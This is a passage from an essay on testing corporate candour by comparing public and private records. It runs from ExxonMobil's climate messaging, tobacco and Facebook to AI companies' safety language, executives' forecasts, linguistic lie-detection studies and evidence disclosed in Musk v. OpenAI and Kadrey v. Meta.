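The comparison partly measures the passage of time, because most of the internal documents are older than the first climate advertorial. Comparing advertorials with research papers from the same years is fairer, and these contradict each other too. Both were public, so anyone with a good library could have found the contradiction without a leak, though few people would have. The median peer-reviewed paper had been cited 21 times, while the advertorials appeared in a newspaper with millions of readers. Supran and Oreskes concluded that the company, which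 had contributed to climate science, had not suppressed it but had misled the public about it.

Exxon's planning documents suggest something worse than tailoring messages to different audiences. In 1980 the company drew up a communications plan aimed at "opinion leaders who are not scientists", and by 1988–89 one of its stated aims was to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. At least one advertorial also misused data. In 2000, ExxonMobil reproduced a graph of past sea temperatures in the Sargasso Sea under the title "Unsettled Science", and Lloyd Keigwin, the scientist who produced the data, called this "very misleading".

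In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (*Science*, 2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested how good the scientists' knowledge was. They searched the internal documents and peer-reviewed papers for graphs and tables that projected future temperatures, and found 16 projections from between 1977 and 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of these, usually with academic colleagues. They compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019, and counted it as accurate if the difference was within the statistical uncertainty. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the measure. On average they showed 0.20 °C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19 °C for independent models from the same era.

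Exxon's managers in 1982 could not have known how accurate their company's climate forecast would be, so its later accuracy does not prove that they trusted it. But the company's scientists gave margins of error about as narrow as those of academics, and their projections ruled out zero human-caused warming. In 2000 Lee Raymond, ExxonMobil's chief executive, wrote that science did not yet understand the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions", although his own researchers had been making them for two decades. His statement was inaccurate, but it is harder to say whether it was insincere, since he may have distrusted their models.

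### The company's objections

ExxonMobil has disputed these findings from the start. In 2015 it complained of "deliberately cherry-picked statements", and in 2020 its vice president of research, Vijay Swarup, published a comment on the first study. Inside Climate News summarised the comment in *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*. Swarup's first main objection was that Greenpeace, a long-standing opponent of the company, had compiled the advertorials, which were a tiny fraction of those in the Times. He also objected that the study used Mobil's advertisements to show inconsistency with Exxon's documents, although the two were separate companies until 1999, and that an outside review had questioned how the study analysed the documents.

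Supran and Oreskes (2020) pointed out in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* that ExxonMobil had paid for that review. They also replied that they could study only a small fraction of the advertorials because no more than 4% took any position on climate change. More usefully, they searched a newspaper archive themselves for a 2020 addendum, rather than relying on Greenpeace, and screened a combined 1,448 advertisements. With the added advertisements, 39 from the original period took a position on whether warming was real and human-caused, and 72% of those expressed doubt, down from 81%. Over all years the figure was 51%. The Greenpeace collection had somewhat exaggerated the doubt, but most of it remained after the new search.

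The lower figure for all years partly reflects a change in the company's language. From 2005, most of the advertorials accepted climate change only implicitly, by discussing ways to cut emissions. Of those, 87% used the word "risk" or "risks", and none said outright that people were changing the climate. Supran and Oreskes (2021), in *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, found the same emphasis on "risk" in a computer analysis of 180 documents. Either lawyers' editing or a deliberate strategy could produce that pattern, and word counts cannot show which did.

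Swarup's point about Mobil is stronger. The internal documents came mostly from Exxon and the advertorials before the merger came from Mobil, so a difference between them does not show that either company contradicted itself. Exxon's plan to emphasise uncertainty also does little to explain why Mobil advertised doubt. Two findings in the reply and addendum weaken this objection without fully answering it. In a 1983 report, Mobil's staff noted scientists' concern that burning fossil fuels could warm the planet, while stressing "considerable scientific uncertainty". Between 2000 and 2004, the merged company ran 16 advertorials that took a position, of which 12 expressed doubt. That is a small sample, but it compares ExxonMobil's own statements with its own scientists' papers.

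When the *Science* paper came out, company spokesman Todd Spitler told reporters that ExxonMobil's understanding had "developed along with that of the broader scientific community", according to Scientific American. That is close to what the paper found, but it doesn't explain the advertisements. He also said that critics had recast "well intended, internal policy debates" as disinformation, Michigan Public (2023) reported. The company may well have debated policy internally, but the research papers show little sign that it was divided over the basic science. Of the 47 papers that took a position, only one expressed only unexcused doubt.

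Supran and Oreskes are not neutral either. They have given expert advice to parties in lawsuits about climate deception, and the Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the 2017 study. But they published the quotations behind their coding of every document, so readers can check it, and Swarup did not challenge any of the original codings.

### A gap with another explanation

New York's attorney general sued ExxonMobil and lost. According to E&E News' *N.Y. loses 'round one,' but fight against Big Oil isn't over*, the state argued that the company told shareholders it used one figure for the future cost of carbon emissions while using another in its internal decisions. The investigation and discovery (when each side must hand over relevant documents) lasted three and a half years and produced millions of pages.

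Ostrager (2019) ruled for the company in *People v Exxon Mobil Corp* after a twelve-day trial. The judge found that since at least 2007 two teams had made separate estimates for different purposes. One estimated how climate policies would affect global demand for oil and gas, and its published figure reached about $80 a ton by 2040 in most rich countries. The other estimated what particular projects might have to pay for their own emissions. Although the state did not need to prove intent, it failed to show a misstatement that would have mattered to a reasonable investor. Ostrager stressed that this was "a securities fraud case, not a climate change case", so the ruling does not settle whether the advertorials were misleading.

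### Tobacco and Facebook

The tobacco industry left a clearer record of deception. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote in a confidential memo that nicotine is addictive. In 1994 the heads of seven American tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told a congressional committee under oath that they believed it was not. Leaks and lawsuits exposed millions of pages of the industry's files, and a 1998 settlement with 46 states required the companies to keep them open to the public. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive smokers. Even with this evidence, it was hard to prove what any one person believed, and prosecutors considered perjury charges over the 1994 testimony but brought none.

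Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, copied internal documents and gave them to regulators and The Wall Street Journal in 2021, shortly before the company renamed itself Meta. Facebook had said publicly that its rules applied to everyone. In a 2019 internal review, staff found that a programme called XCheck shielded many prominent users from normal enforcement, and wrote, "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly." A company spokesman said that criticism of XCheck was fair, but that its purpose was to add a second check on difficult cases. This looks like decoupling that staff had noticed and reported. A set of slides on Instagram and teenage girls is more ambiguous. Researchers had written that the app made body image worse for one in three girls. Facebook replied that this meant girls who already had such worries, and that many girls with other problems said the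 app helped.

### What follows for AI companies

These cases show that comparing private and public documents can clear a company as well as incriminate it. We cannot infer from them how often companies deceive the public, because prosecutors, reporters or employees opened these files after they already suspected something. Suppose that 10 companies in 100 are deceiving the public, and that suspicion leads investigators to open the files of 8 of them and of 4 honest companies. Two-thirds of the opened files would then reveal deception, although only a tenth of the companies are deceptive. The cases could also lead us to underestimate deception, since unopened files may hide deception that nobody suspected.

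Oil, tobacco and social media companies played down harms that their own staff had described, whereas the leaders of AI companies often talk publicly about the dangers of their technology. An internal memo calling advanced AI dangerous would therefore not embarrass Anthropic or OpenAI. A memo would be more damaging if it showed that their leaders were much less worried in private, or that they had done something they had promised not to do. A company can also speak freely about the dangers of AI in general while playing down a fault in the model it is about to sell, which would be closer to what ExxonMobil did.

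Lawsuits have made public some of AI companies' internal documents, though nothing on the scale of the tobacco archive. But part of Supran and Oreskes' method needs no leak or lawsuit. AI companies publish technical papers for specialists and advertisements for everyone else, and a researcher could classify the claims in each and compare them.

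## Reading what companies and their leaders say in public

AI companies publish so much that anyone can compare their wording across documents, as Supran and Oreskes did with ExxonMobil. How much a phrase reveals depends on who wrote it and how many others edited it before publication.

### Who writes what

Blog posts and safety pages usually don't name an author. Communications and policy staff write most of them for customers, journalists and officials, and the text is probably edited more than a company's other public statements.

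The main readers of system cards are other specialists. Companies edit the cards too, but a table of test results is harder to soften than a paragraph about values.

Outsiders rarely learn how much of a signed essay the executive wrote. Interviewers choose their own questions, so an executive may have to address a subject that the company's website avoids. But most executives prepare for the obvious questions, and editors may cut the answers.

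Employees' posts on social media probably go through the least editing. The writer may know a project better than the press office does, but sees only part of the company and may own shares in it. Employees also have good reason not to criticise the company while they work there. Leike, for example, published his complaint about "shiny products" as he left.

### Studying the wording

Researchers can handle this much text by classifying it systematically, as De, Lima and Zou (2026) did for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in *What is Safety?*. They searched each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and collected 75 documents from the top 25 results for each. They left out marketing and anything written by outsiders. Of the 75 documents, 38 were updates, such as announcements of new policies or committees, 28 were opinion pieces, and 9 were help pages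 or research documents.

The researchers used *critical discourse analysis*, which examines how language makes some arrangements of power seem natural. One researcher read a sample of the documents and drafted labels for the topics they discussed, such as "Developer Responsibility", and a second helped revise the labels. Both tested them on more documents before the first researcher applied them to all 75. She also labelled rhetorical habits such as metaphors, and the team looked for patterns and omissions.

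Their main finding is that the companies wrote constantly about responsibility, a duty to act well in future, but were vague about accountability, the obligation to explain and justify harm that has already happened. The companies spread responsibility across many parties. OpenAI declared that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Google placed companies and developers at "the frontline of defense" against bad actors, but it also wanted guidance from governments and civil society, and it worried that users would trust AI too much. The documents rarely made clear who would face consequences if a model hurt someone. Google urged governments to be cautious about changing liability law, and Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible".

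The companies also described safety as work that nobody can finish before release. "There is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", OpenAI wrote. That is probably true, but De and colleagues point out that companies can also use such language to excuse failures. They also noticed that the companies tend to compare AI with dangerous industries. Anthropic, for example, likened AI testing to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and flight tests for new aircraft. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to the AI industry, because regulators can close a nuclear plant or ground an aircraft but mostly have no such power over AI developers.

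None of this shows what the companies do. De and colleagues write that the language illuminates gaps between commitments and "operational practices", but their 75 documents contain no independent evidence about practices. They acknowledge that they studied only public texts and that their readings are interpretive. Unlike Supran and Oreskes, they don't report how often two readers agreed. They also set out to warn their own field against adopting the companies' framing, so a team more sympathetic to the companies might have labelled some passages differently.

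Even if the study's interpretation is right, vague language about accountability is weak evidence of bad faith. Lawyers would advise almost any company not to announce in advance that it will pay for harm, so sincere and insincere companies would write much the same thing. It would be more informative if one of the three companies had been specific where the others were vague, but the study focuses mainly on what they have in common.

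### Scoring the forecasts

Forecasts are easier to judge because eventually they come true or they don't. The writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but were still too cautious. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

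Company leaders were largely the only group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd thinks anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

The individual predictions are more mixed. In March 2025, according to Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026), Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. A contributor to *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of such forecasts, concluded that Amodei was probably wrong, though the true figure might be "pretty high". A firmer judgment is difficult because the forecast, as reported, does not specify whose code he meant. Todd's rule of thumb would have moved the deadline from September 2025 to September 2026.

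Musk's forecast was a clearer miss. In late 2024 he predicted that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. But Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who foresaw how quickly AI would advance in mathematics. When Schmidt made that forecast in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

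Other reviews of AI forecasts have reached different conclusions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted only one of five settled forecasts as a hit. The misses included forecasts by Amodei and Musk, and Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. But the site collects "the loudest public predictions", which are more likely to be exaggerated. Todd relied heavily on standard test scores and company revenue, both of which rose very fast. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than forecasts based on such tests had projected. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was mostly close. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, forecasters had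 expected 40% and the best result was 40.7%.

Marcus, the critic who dismissed Schmidt's forecast, argues in *Promises are cheap* that chief executives have realised they face no consequences for such predictions. He cites Musk's promise in 2019 of a million robotaxis by 2020. He is right that executives rarely suffer much for a wrong forecast. But their forecasts can still be informative, and listeners can work out from a long enough record how far to discount them. The record Todd describes suggests a modest discount on claims about what AI will be able to do.

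A forecast by Anthropic will soon provide a larger test. In March 2025 the company told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Its definition included matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated the forecast in terms that outsiders could check and explained why its writer was sceptical. Few companies make forecasts this precise, though people may still disagree about which disciplines count.

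A good forecasting record shows that someone knows the subject, but not that they are candid about why they are speaking. Executives see models before the public does and decide how much to spend on the next ones, so they ought to forecast the technology better than outsiders. An executive who wanted to warn the public and one who wanted to raise money could both have predicted the same test scores, and both might have been slightly too optimistic. Internal documents from lawsuits are better evidence than a forecasting record on whether warnings of catastrophe are a form of marketing.

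Skill at predicting one subject also does not carry over to another. Wolfe (2026) reports in *A.I. Predictions Failing To Come True* that Altman said he and his colleagues were "roughly right on technological predictions" but "pretty wrong" about the social and economic effects. Someone deciding whether to trust an AI executive on jobs should therefore look at the executive's past predictions about jobs.

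### Detecting lies from language

Some researchers have tried to detect deception from the words alone. Quarterly calls between executives and investors are useful for this because a company sometimes has to correct its accounts later. Such a correction, called a restatement, shows that the figures discussed on the call were wrong.

Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012), in *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, collected 29,663 transcripts of calls by US companies from September 2003 to May 2007. They treated everything a chief executive (CEO) or chief financial officer said on a call as a single text, and labelled it deceptive if the company later made a serious restatement. They labelled about 14% of the CEOs' calls deceptive under the loosest of their four definitions of "serious", and 1.6% under the strictest, which required an enforcement release by the US Securities and Exchange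 Commission. They built a statistical model from counts of words in categories such as negations, hesitations and extreme praise, and tested it on calls they had not used to build it.

The model did only a little better than chance. Given one deceptive and one truthful call, it rated the deceptive one as more suspicious 57–63% of the time for CEOs and 58–67% for CFOs, depending on the definition of deception, compared with 50% for guessing.

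We can turn this into a likelihood ratio. Take the definition that counts restatements involving an investigation, a class action or an admission of fraud or irregularity, which applied to 7.9% of the CEOs' calls. If an investor flags the tenth of calls with the highest scores, the flag catches 19.1% of the deceptive calls and wrongly catches 9.2% of the truthful ones:

likelihood ratio = 19.1 / 9.2 ≈ 2.1

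The flag therefore raises the probability of deception from about 8% to about 15%, so roughly 85 of every 100 flagged calls are truthful. That may help an investor choosing among hundreds of companies, but it is a poor basis for accusing one person.

*Linguistic Deception Detection*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, praised an earlier version of the study but warned against treating it as a lie detector. In that version the model classified 64% of the calls by CEOs of financial firms correctly. Calling every call truthful would have been right about 90% of the time, because deceptive calls are rare. The post also stressed that the labels applied to whole calls, so they did not identify which answer, if any, was a lie.

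The verbal cues of deception are also inconsistent. Deceptive CEOs used more extreme praise, such as "fantastic", and fewer anxious words, whereas deceptive CFOs used more negations. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019), a review of the field, links deception to words of certainty among CFOs but to hesitation among CEOs. Both groups used phrases like "you know" more often when deceiving, but that link disappeared when Larcker and Zakolyukina compared executives with their own earlier calls. The adjusted model still detected deception better than chance.

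The odds of deception, as defined above, were twice as high when a CEO used 29 more words of extreme praise in a call of typical length. By this measure, an AI founder who always talks that way would look suspicious in every interview.

Larcker and Zakolyukina acknowledged that they could not be sure the executives knew the accounts were wrong. Investor relations firms also told them that executives sometimes rehearse extensively for these calls. Such rehearsal would make deception very hard to detect, and AI companies edit their essays and blog posts more than anyone can edit a live answer.

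*Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?* (Efe, Sapra and Ahmed, 2026) compared 109 calls that came before restatements with 218 calls by similar companies. Given one call from each group, its text model ranked the one that came before a restatement higher 63% of the time, about as often as Larcker and Zakolyukina's. A model without the call text, which used public facts such as the company's size, losses and late filings, did so 65% of the time. Adding the text to those facts produced no detectable improvement, although the sample was too small to rule out a useful one.

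Much of the text model's success came from companies linked to shell firms that go public to buy private businesses. Many of these companies restated their accounts after SEC staff issued a statement on one accounting question in 2021, so their restatements had little to do with lying. Without those cases, the model was no longer clearly better than chance.

A large language model scored 67%, slightly above the score from the public facts, but it could name the company in 66% of the transcripts even after the researchers had removed the names. It scored 65% when given only the company's name and the date of the call, so it may have relied on training data about what happened next. Asking a chatbot whether Altman sounds honest has the same problem, because its answer may reflect his reputation more than the words it was given.

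Recordings may reveal more than transcripts. *Lie to me* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) studied 1,039 calls, 212 of which were linked to late filings with the SEC. An AI system that rated the transcripts for evasiveness scored 55% at identifying those calls, and adding the audio raised this to about 89%. But a late filing doesn't show that anyone lied, and call length alone scored 71%, so the audio result may reflect a company in trouble as much as evasiveness.

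These methods would be even harder to apply to AI executives. Accounting researchers can use restatements to identify earnings calls that contained false figures, but there is no comparable list of statements about AI safety that the speaker knew to be false. A developer would have to train the tool on people discussing revenue and assume that the signs of lying are the same when people discuss superintelligence.

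### Keeping a record of the words

Readers learn more from a public statement if they record who said it, when, in what exact words, and what would make it false. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to be proven false, but internal records could confirm or contradict OpenAI's statement that it spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training. Saving a copy also helps, since companies can edit their websites. Todd linked to an archived version of his own 2025 article when he graded himself.

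De and colleagues have preserved their 75 documents as they stood in July 2025. Researchers could repeat the search to see which commitments have become vaguer and which subjects have disappeared. Revisions to safety frameworks matter most because they can change what a company has promised to do.

Comparing companies can also show what one of them hasn't published. Naam made little use of Anthropic's data because, he wrote, the company had not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Outsiders can reasonably ask Anthropic why it hasn't published such data when a rival has, though it may not have collected the same figures.

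A change of tone is harder to interpret. According to Wolfe, Amodei once warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level jobs, but by mid-2026 he was talking about how firms can "do the same thing with less resources". The economist David Autor suggested that AI executives may have noticed the labour market changing more slowly than they expected, or realised that it is bad business to say your product will destroy the economy. Wolfe adds that the earlier warnings may have been hype.

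The public statements fit all three explanations, but a company's internal forecasts could help distinguish them. If its estimates of job losses fell before its leaders changed their tone, the leaders had probably learned something. If the estimates stayed the same, the leaders had probably changed only their messaging.

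## What court cases have brought out

Companies seldom publish the messages and forecasts that would show whether an executive believed a statement. A lawsuit can force a company to hand them to its opponent, and some then become public. Among AI cases, Musk's suit against OpenAI, which he co-founded in 2015 and left in 2018, has probably exposed the most about a company's early decisions.

### How a private message becomes public

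In the discovery stage of a US lawsuit, each side can ask the other in writing for documents, such as every message between two executives about a particular decision. The recipient's lawyers search its email, chat logs and devices and must hand over what is relevant, even if it helps the opponent, though they can hold back confidential legal advice. These documents don't automatically become public, because the two sides usually agree to keep them confidential.

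A document typically becomes public when a lawyer attaches it to a court filing or shows it to a jury as an exhibit. CBS News reported that the jury in Musk's case saw texts from November 2023 in which Altman asked a colleague whether things were going well and she answered "Sam this is very bad". A company can ask the judge to seal a document, keeping it out of the public file, or to black out parts of it. Parts of a sealed document can still become public. In January 2026, the judge quoted passages from the private notes of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, in a public ruling while the notes were still under seal, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026).

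Lawyers also question witnesses under oath before trial, in *depositions*, and can play the recordings to the jury. Sometimes a company must name a witness to answer on its behalf. OpenAI's witness confirmed that after the company set up its for-profit arm in 2019, it transferred "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property to that arm.

### What the founders told Musk in 2017

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In 2017 the founders came to think that donations could not pay for AGI, and they discussed setting up a for-profit company with him. The talks broke down. On September 20, Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made "a firm commitment to stay", and that otherwise they should do something on their own.

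Musk later claimed that the assurances he received over the next few months were false. In her ruling of January 15, 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers compared them with Brockman's notes, which Musk calls a diary. The table draws on FindLaw's text of the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. A "b-corp" here is a public benefit corporation, the form OpenAI's business later took. Ilya Sutskever was another co-founder.

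| When | What the founders told Musk | What Brockman wrote privately |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | Altman: "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman: would like to continue with it | "the only chance we have to get out from Elon"; "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" |
| Early November 2017 | Brockman and Sutskever: ways to raise more donations | "we truly want the b-corp" |
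| Later in November 2017 | | "maybe we should flip to a for profit" |
| January 2018 | Brockman: OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit | |

Musk left the board in February 2018, and OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in March 2019.

The notes from November 6 are the most damaging. Brockman wrote that the founders "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He may have been admitting that his earlier assurance was false, or honestly deciding not to make a promise he might break. His prediction that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end" is harder to read innocently.

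The evidence of what Brockman told Musk is also weaker than it looks, because it comes from a summary by Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and was his link to OpenAI. The ruling describes Brockman's September assurance as an email to Zilis, but Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) describes it as an email from Zilis to Musk, and the released text supports this.

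The ruling left open whether anyone had lied. OpenAI had asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, and a judge considering such a request must read the evidence in the other side's favour. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive", and she left the question to a jury. In March 2025, she had refused Musk an immediate order to stop OpenAI's conversion. To get it, he had to show that he was likely to win. She called the emails "highly suggestive" but thought it a "toss-up" whether his donations had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

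### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (January 16, 2026) includes longer passages from the notes. Its best example is a remark by Musk. His lawyers had written that he insisted OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". In Brockman's notes of the September call, Musk asked how to move from a nonprofit to something that was essentially philanthropic "and is B-corp or C-corp or something" (a C-corp is an ordinary US company). The lawyers left out the half of the sentence in which Musk was planning a for-profit. Gonzalez Rogers's ruling repeats much the same shortened phrase in its account of the undisputed facts, so a court's summary can repeat one side's selective quotation.

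OpenAI also gave a different context for the November passage. According to the company, Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to "commit" to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for a period and agreeing not to poach staff. It says they declined because they thought it would be deceptive to accept and create a for-profit later. On this account, "cannot say that we are committed" meant that they were unwilling to mislead him.

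OpenAI also argued that Musk had objected to losing control more than to profit. It said he had asked for majority equity and full control, had said he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars, and had talked about his children controlling AGI. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Altman repeated under oath the point about control passing to Musk's children. Musk's email of September 13, 2017 partly supports OpenAI's argument. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", although he expected that to change quickly. A week later, Sutskever and Brockman told him they feared he would keep control.

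OpenAI's selection was not neutral either. Its post omits Brockman's question about reaching $1 billion and his remark that "it would be nice to be making the billions". The post also says that the founders' preference for a b-corp was no secret. That was true in July 2017, when Brockman emailed Musk a plan that included a for-profit from 2018. But if Musk still knew of the preference in November, it is odd that Brockman expected him to complain of dishonesty and thought the complaint would be correct.

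Brockman's notes contain less about Altman. According to OpenAI's longer version, Altman said on November 6 that if the other two were not going to be happy with the nonprofit, "let's figure out the b-corp". Six weeks earlier, he had told Musk he was enthusiastic about the nonprofit. He may have changed his mind, or never cared much either way, since in the same notes he calls his views weakly held.

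Neither side's simplest account fits the court record. Musk was not defending a pure nonprofit, and Brockman, at least, let him believe the founders were more settled on one than they were.

### What witnesses said about Altman

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and gave few details. Outsiders could not tell whether this was the real reason. Several of the people involved testified under oath at the trial in April and May 2026.

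Mira Murati, the former technology chief who briefly replaced Altman, testified in a recorded deposition that she was concerned about him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Jurors also watched a former director who had voted for the dismissal describe a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*, 2026). Helen Toner, another director who voted for the dismissal, said the decision began with an approach by Sutskever (Global News).

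In testimony quoted by California Insider, Altman said, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and attributed the episode to misunderstandings. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he always told the truth. Altman answered that he typically did but had told the occasional lie, Daily Journal reported. He also doubted that a lack of candour was the full reason for his dismissal, because the board had asked him to come back the next morning. This is a weak argument, because directors under pressure from investors and staff could have wanted him back while still thinking he was dishonest.

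The testimony is good evidence that the directors meant what they announced, but weaker evidence that they were right. Murati later founded a competing AI company, Toner lost her seat when Altman returned, and all of them were recalling events from two and a half years earlier. Still, they agree on the pattern, and Murati worked closely with Altman. After two weeks of the trial, Bloomberg's reporter had seen no "smoking-gun document", and the judge remarked that the case came down to whom the jurors would believe, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026).

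The complaints concern what Altman told colleagues and directors, and they do not show that his public statements were false. They still matter to outsiders because even the directors, who had a legal right to information, felt that they were not getting it, and the public has no such right.

### What the jury decided

On May 18, 2026, a nine-person jury found after about two hours that Musk had sued too late. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains that the jury was advisory, so the final decision was up to the judge, Gonzalez Rogers. She accepted the verdict the same day and dismissed the claims.

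The verdict form covered two main claims, that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and that it had unjustly enriched itself. For each, the jurors first had to decide whether Musk had sued too late. They found that he had, so they skipped the remaining questions, as the form instructed, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a law firm's review of the case. As a result, they never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise. The fraud claim, for which Brockman's notes mattered most, was not on the form.

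Musk sued in August 2024, and the cut-off dates for his claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). By then OpenAI had announced its for-profit arm and Microsoft's investment. The verdict fits OpenAI's argument that Musk had long known about the change, but it doesn't settle what the founders intended in 2017.

Both sides claimed more than the verdict decided. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reported that Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal. The verdict was a technicality in that it avoided the main question, but the judge saw "a substantial amount of evidence" to support it. OpenAI's lead lawyer, Bill Savitt, said the jurors had quickly seen the lawsuit as an after-the-fact contrivance, but nobody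 had asked them to decide that. By mid-August Musk had not filed the appeal, and the judge had not issued the separate final judgment that Musk had requested so he could appeal at once. His competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending.

### Whether warnings of catastrophe are marketing

Critics say that AI executives warn of catastrophe to make their products seem powerful and so attract investors. OpenAI's early correspondence offers a partial test of this claim, since it dates from long before the company had anything to sell. If the founders had invented the fear to promote a product, it should be missing from their 2015 messages to each other.

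OpenAI's founders discussed AI's danger to humanity in private from the start. On May 25, 2015, in an email reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman told Musk he had been thinking about "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI". He thought it almost certainly wasn't, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. A month later he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In November he proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. In Brockman's notes of a September 2017 call, Sutskever defines the mission as to "minimize ex risk", meaning the risk of human extinction. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies".

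This is strong evidence against the claim that the fear was invented to sell chatbots, because ChatGPT was still years away. It is much weaker evidence against the subtler claim that the fear was voiced to win over Musk, who was already known for his worries about AI. Altman was asking for his support, and someone who wanted Musk's money might have sent the same email without sharing the fear. Brockman's notes are somewhat better evidence because he wrote them for himself, but Musk was on that call too.

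OpenAI's founders thought about how their ideas would sound, most clearly in private emails about openness. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for a while, for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". Two months later, in a draft answer to a fact-checker at Wired magazine, Brockman acknowledged that giving away research might not always be best. He gave safety as the reason and did not mention recruitment, which is selective disclosure on a small scale. In January 2018, in the same email as his line about everyone dying, Brockman called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool".

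The founders had this fear early on, and they also knew that looking principled was useful. That doesn't explain why OpenAI's executives talk about catastrophe today. Musk and Sutskever have left, and AP put the company's value at $852 billion at the time of the verdict. An executive can sincerely hold a fear for a decade and still choose when to voice it based on what the company needs. The emails also don't help us assess Anthropic, whose leaders are not among the correspondents. Testing the claim for 2026 would require recent documents.

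### Inside Microsoft and Meta

The case against OpenAI also made some of Microsoft's internal records public. In March 2018, Altman sent Microsoft a plan for a new commercial venture. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in a message to colleagues whether "the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans". He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open project so that its staff could use it to build a closed, for-profit one. Microsoft invested $1 billion the following year and more than $12 billion after that. It pointed out in court that OpenAI had guaranteed in each agreement that the deal broke no obligation to anyone else. Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury should decide whether Microsoft knew of any wrongdoing, but that claim also failed because it was filed too late.

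A separate lawsuit, *Kadrey v. Meta*, exposed a decision Meta had meant to keep quiet. Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and other authors accused Meta of training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Meta asked the court to redact much of what its staff had written. In January 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria largely refused, concluding that the company was trying to avoid bad publicity rather than protect business secrets.

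Messages disclosed in court showed that Meta employees knew Library Genesis, a huge online book collection, was pirated. They raised the question of using it with Zuckerberg, after which the AI team had approval to use it for Llama 3. One manager's list of conditions included not disclosing that Meta had used it. When Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, it said publicly that all the training text came from "publicly available sources". That is literally true of a pirate website that anyone can visit, but few readers would have thought the phrase included one.

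Meta argued that training on the books was fair use, a legal exception to copyright. In June 2025 Chhabria ruled for the company on that question, largely because the authors' lawyers had made the wrong arguments. The Meta messages are clearer evidence about public statements than Brockman's notes, because they record an actual decision and a plan not to disclose it, and the related public statement came soon afterwards.

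### What the files leave out

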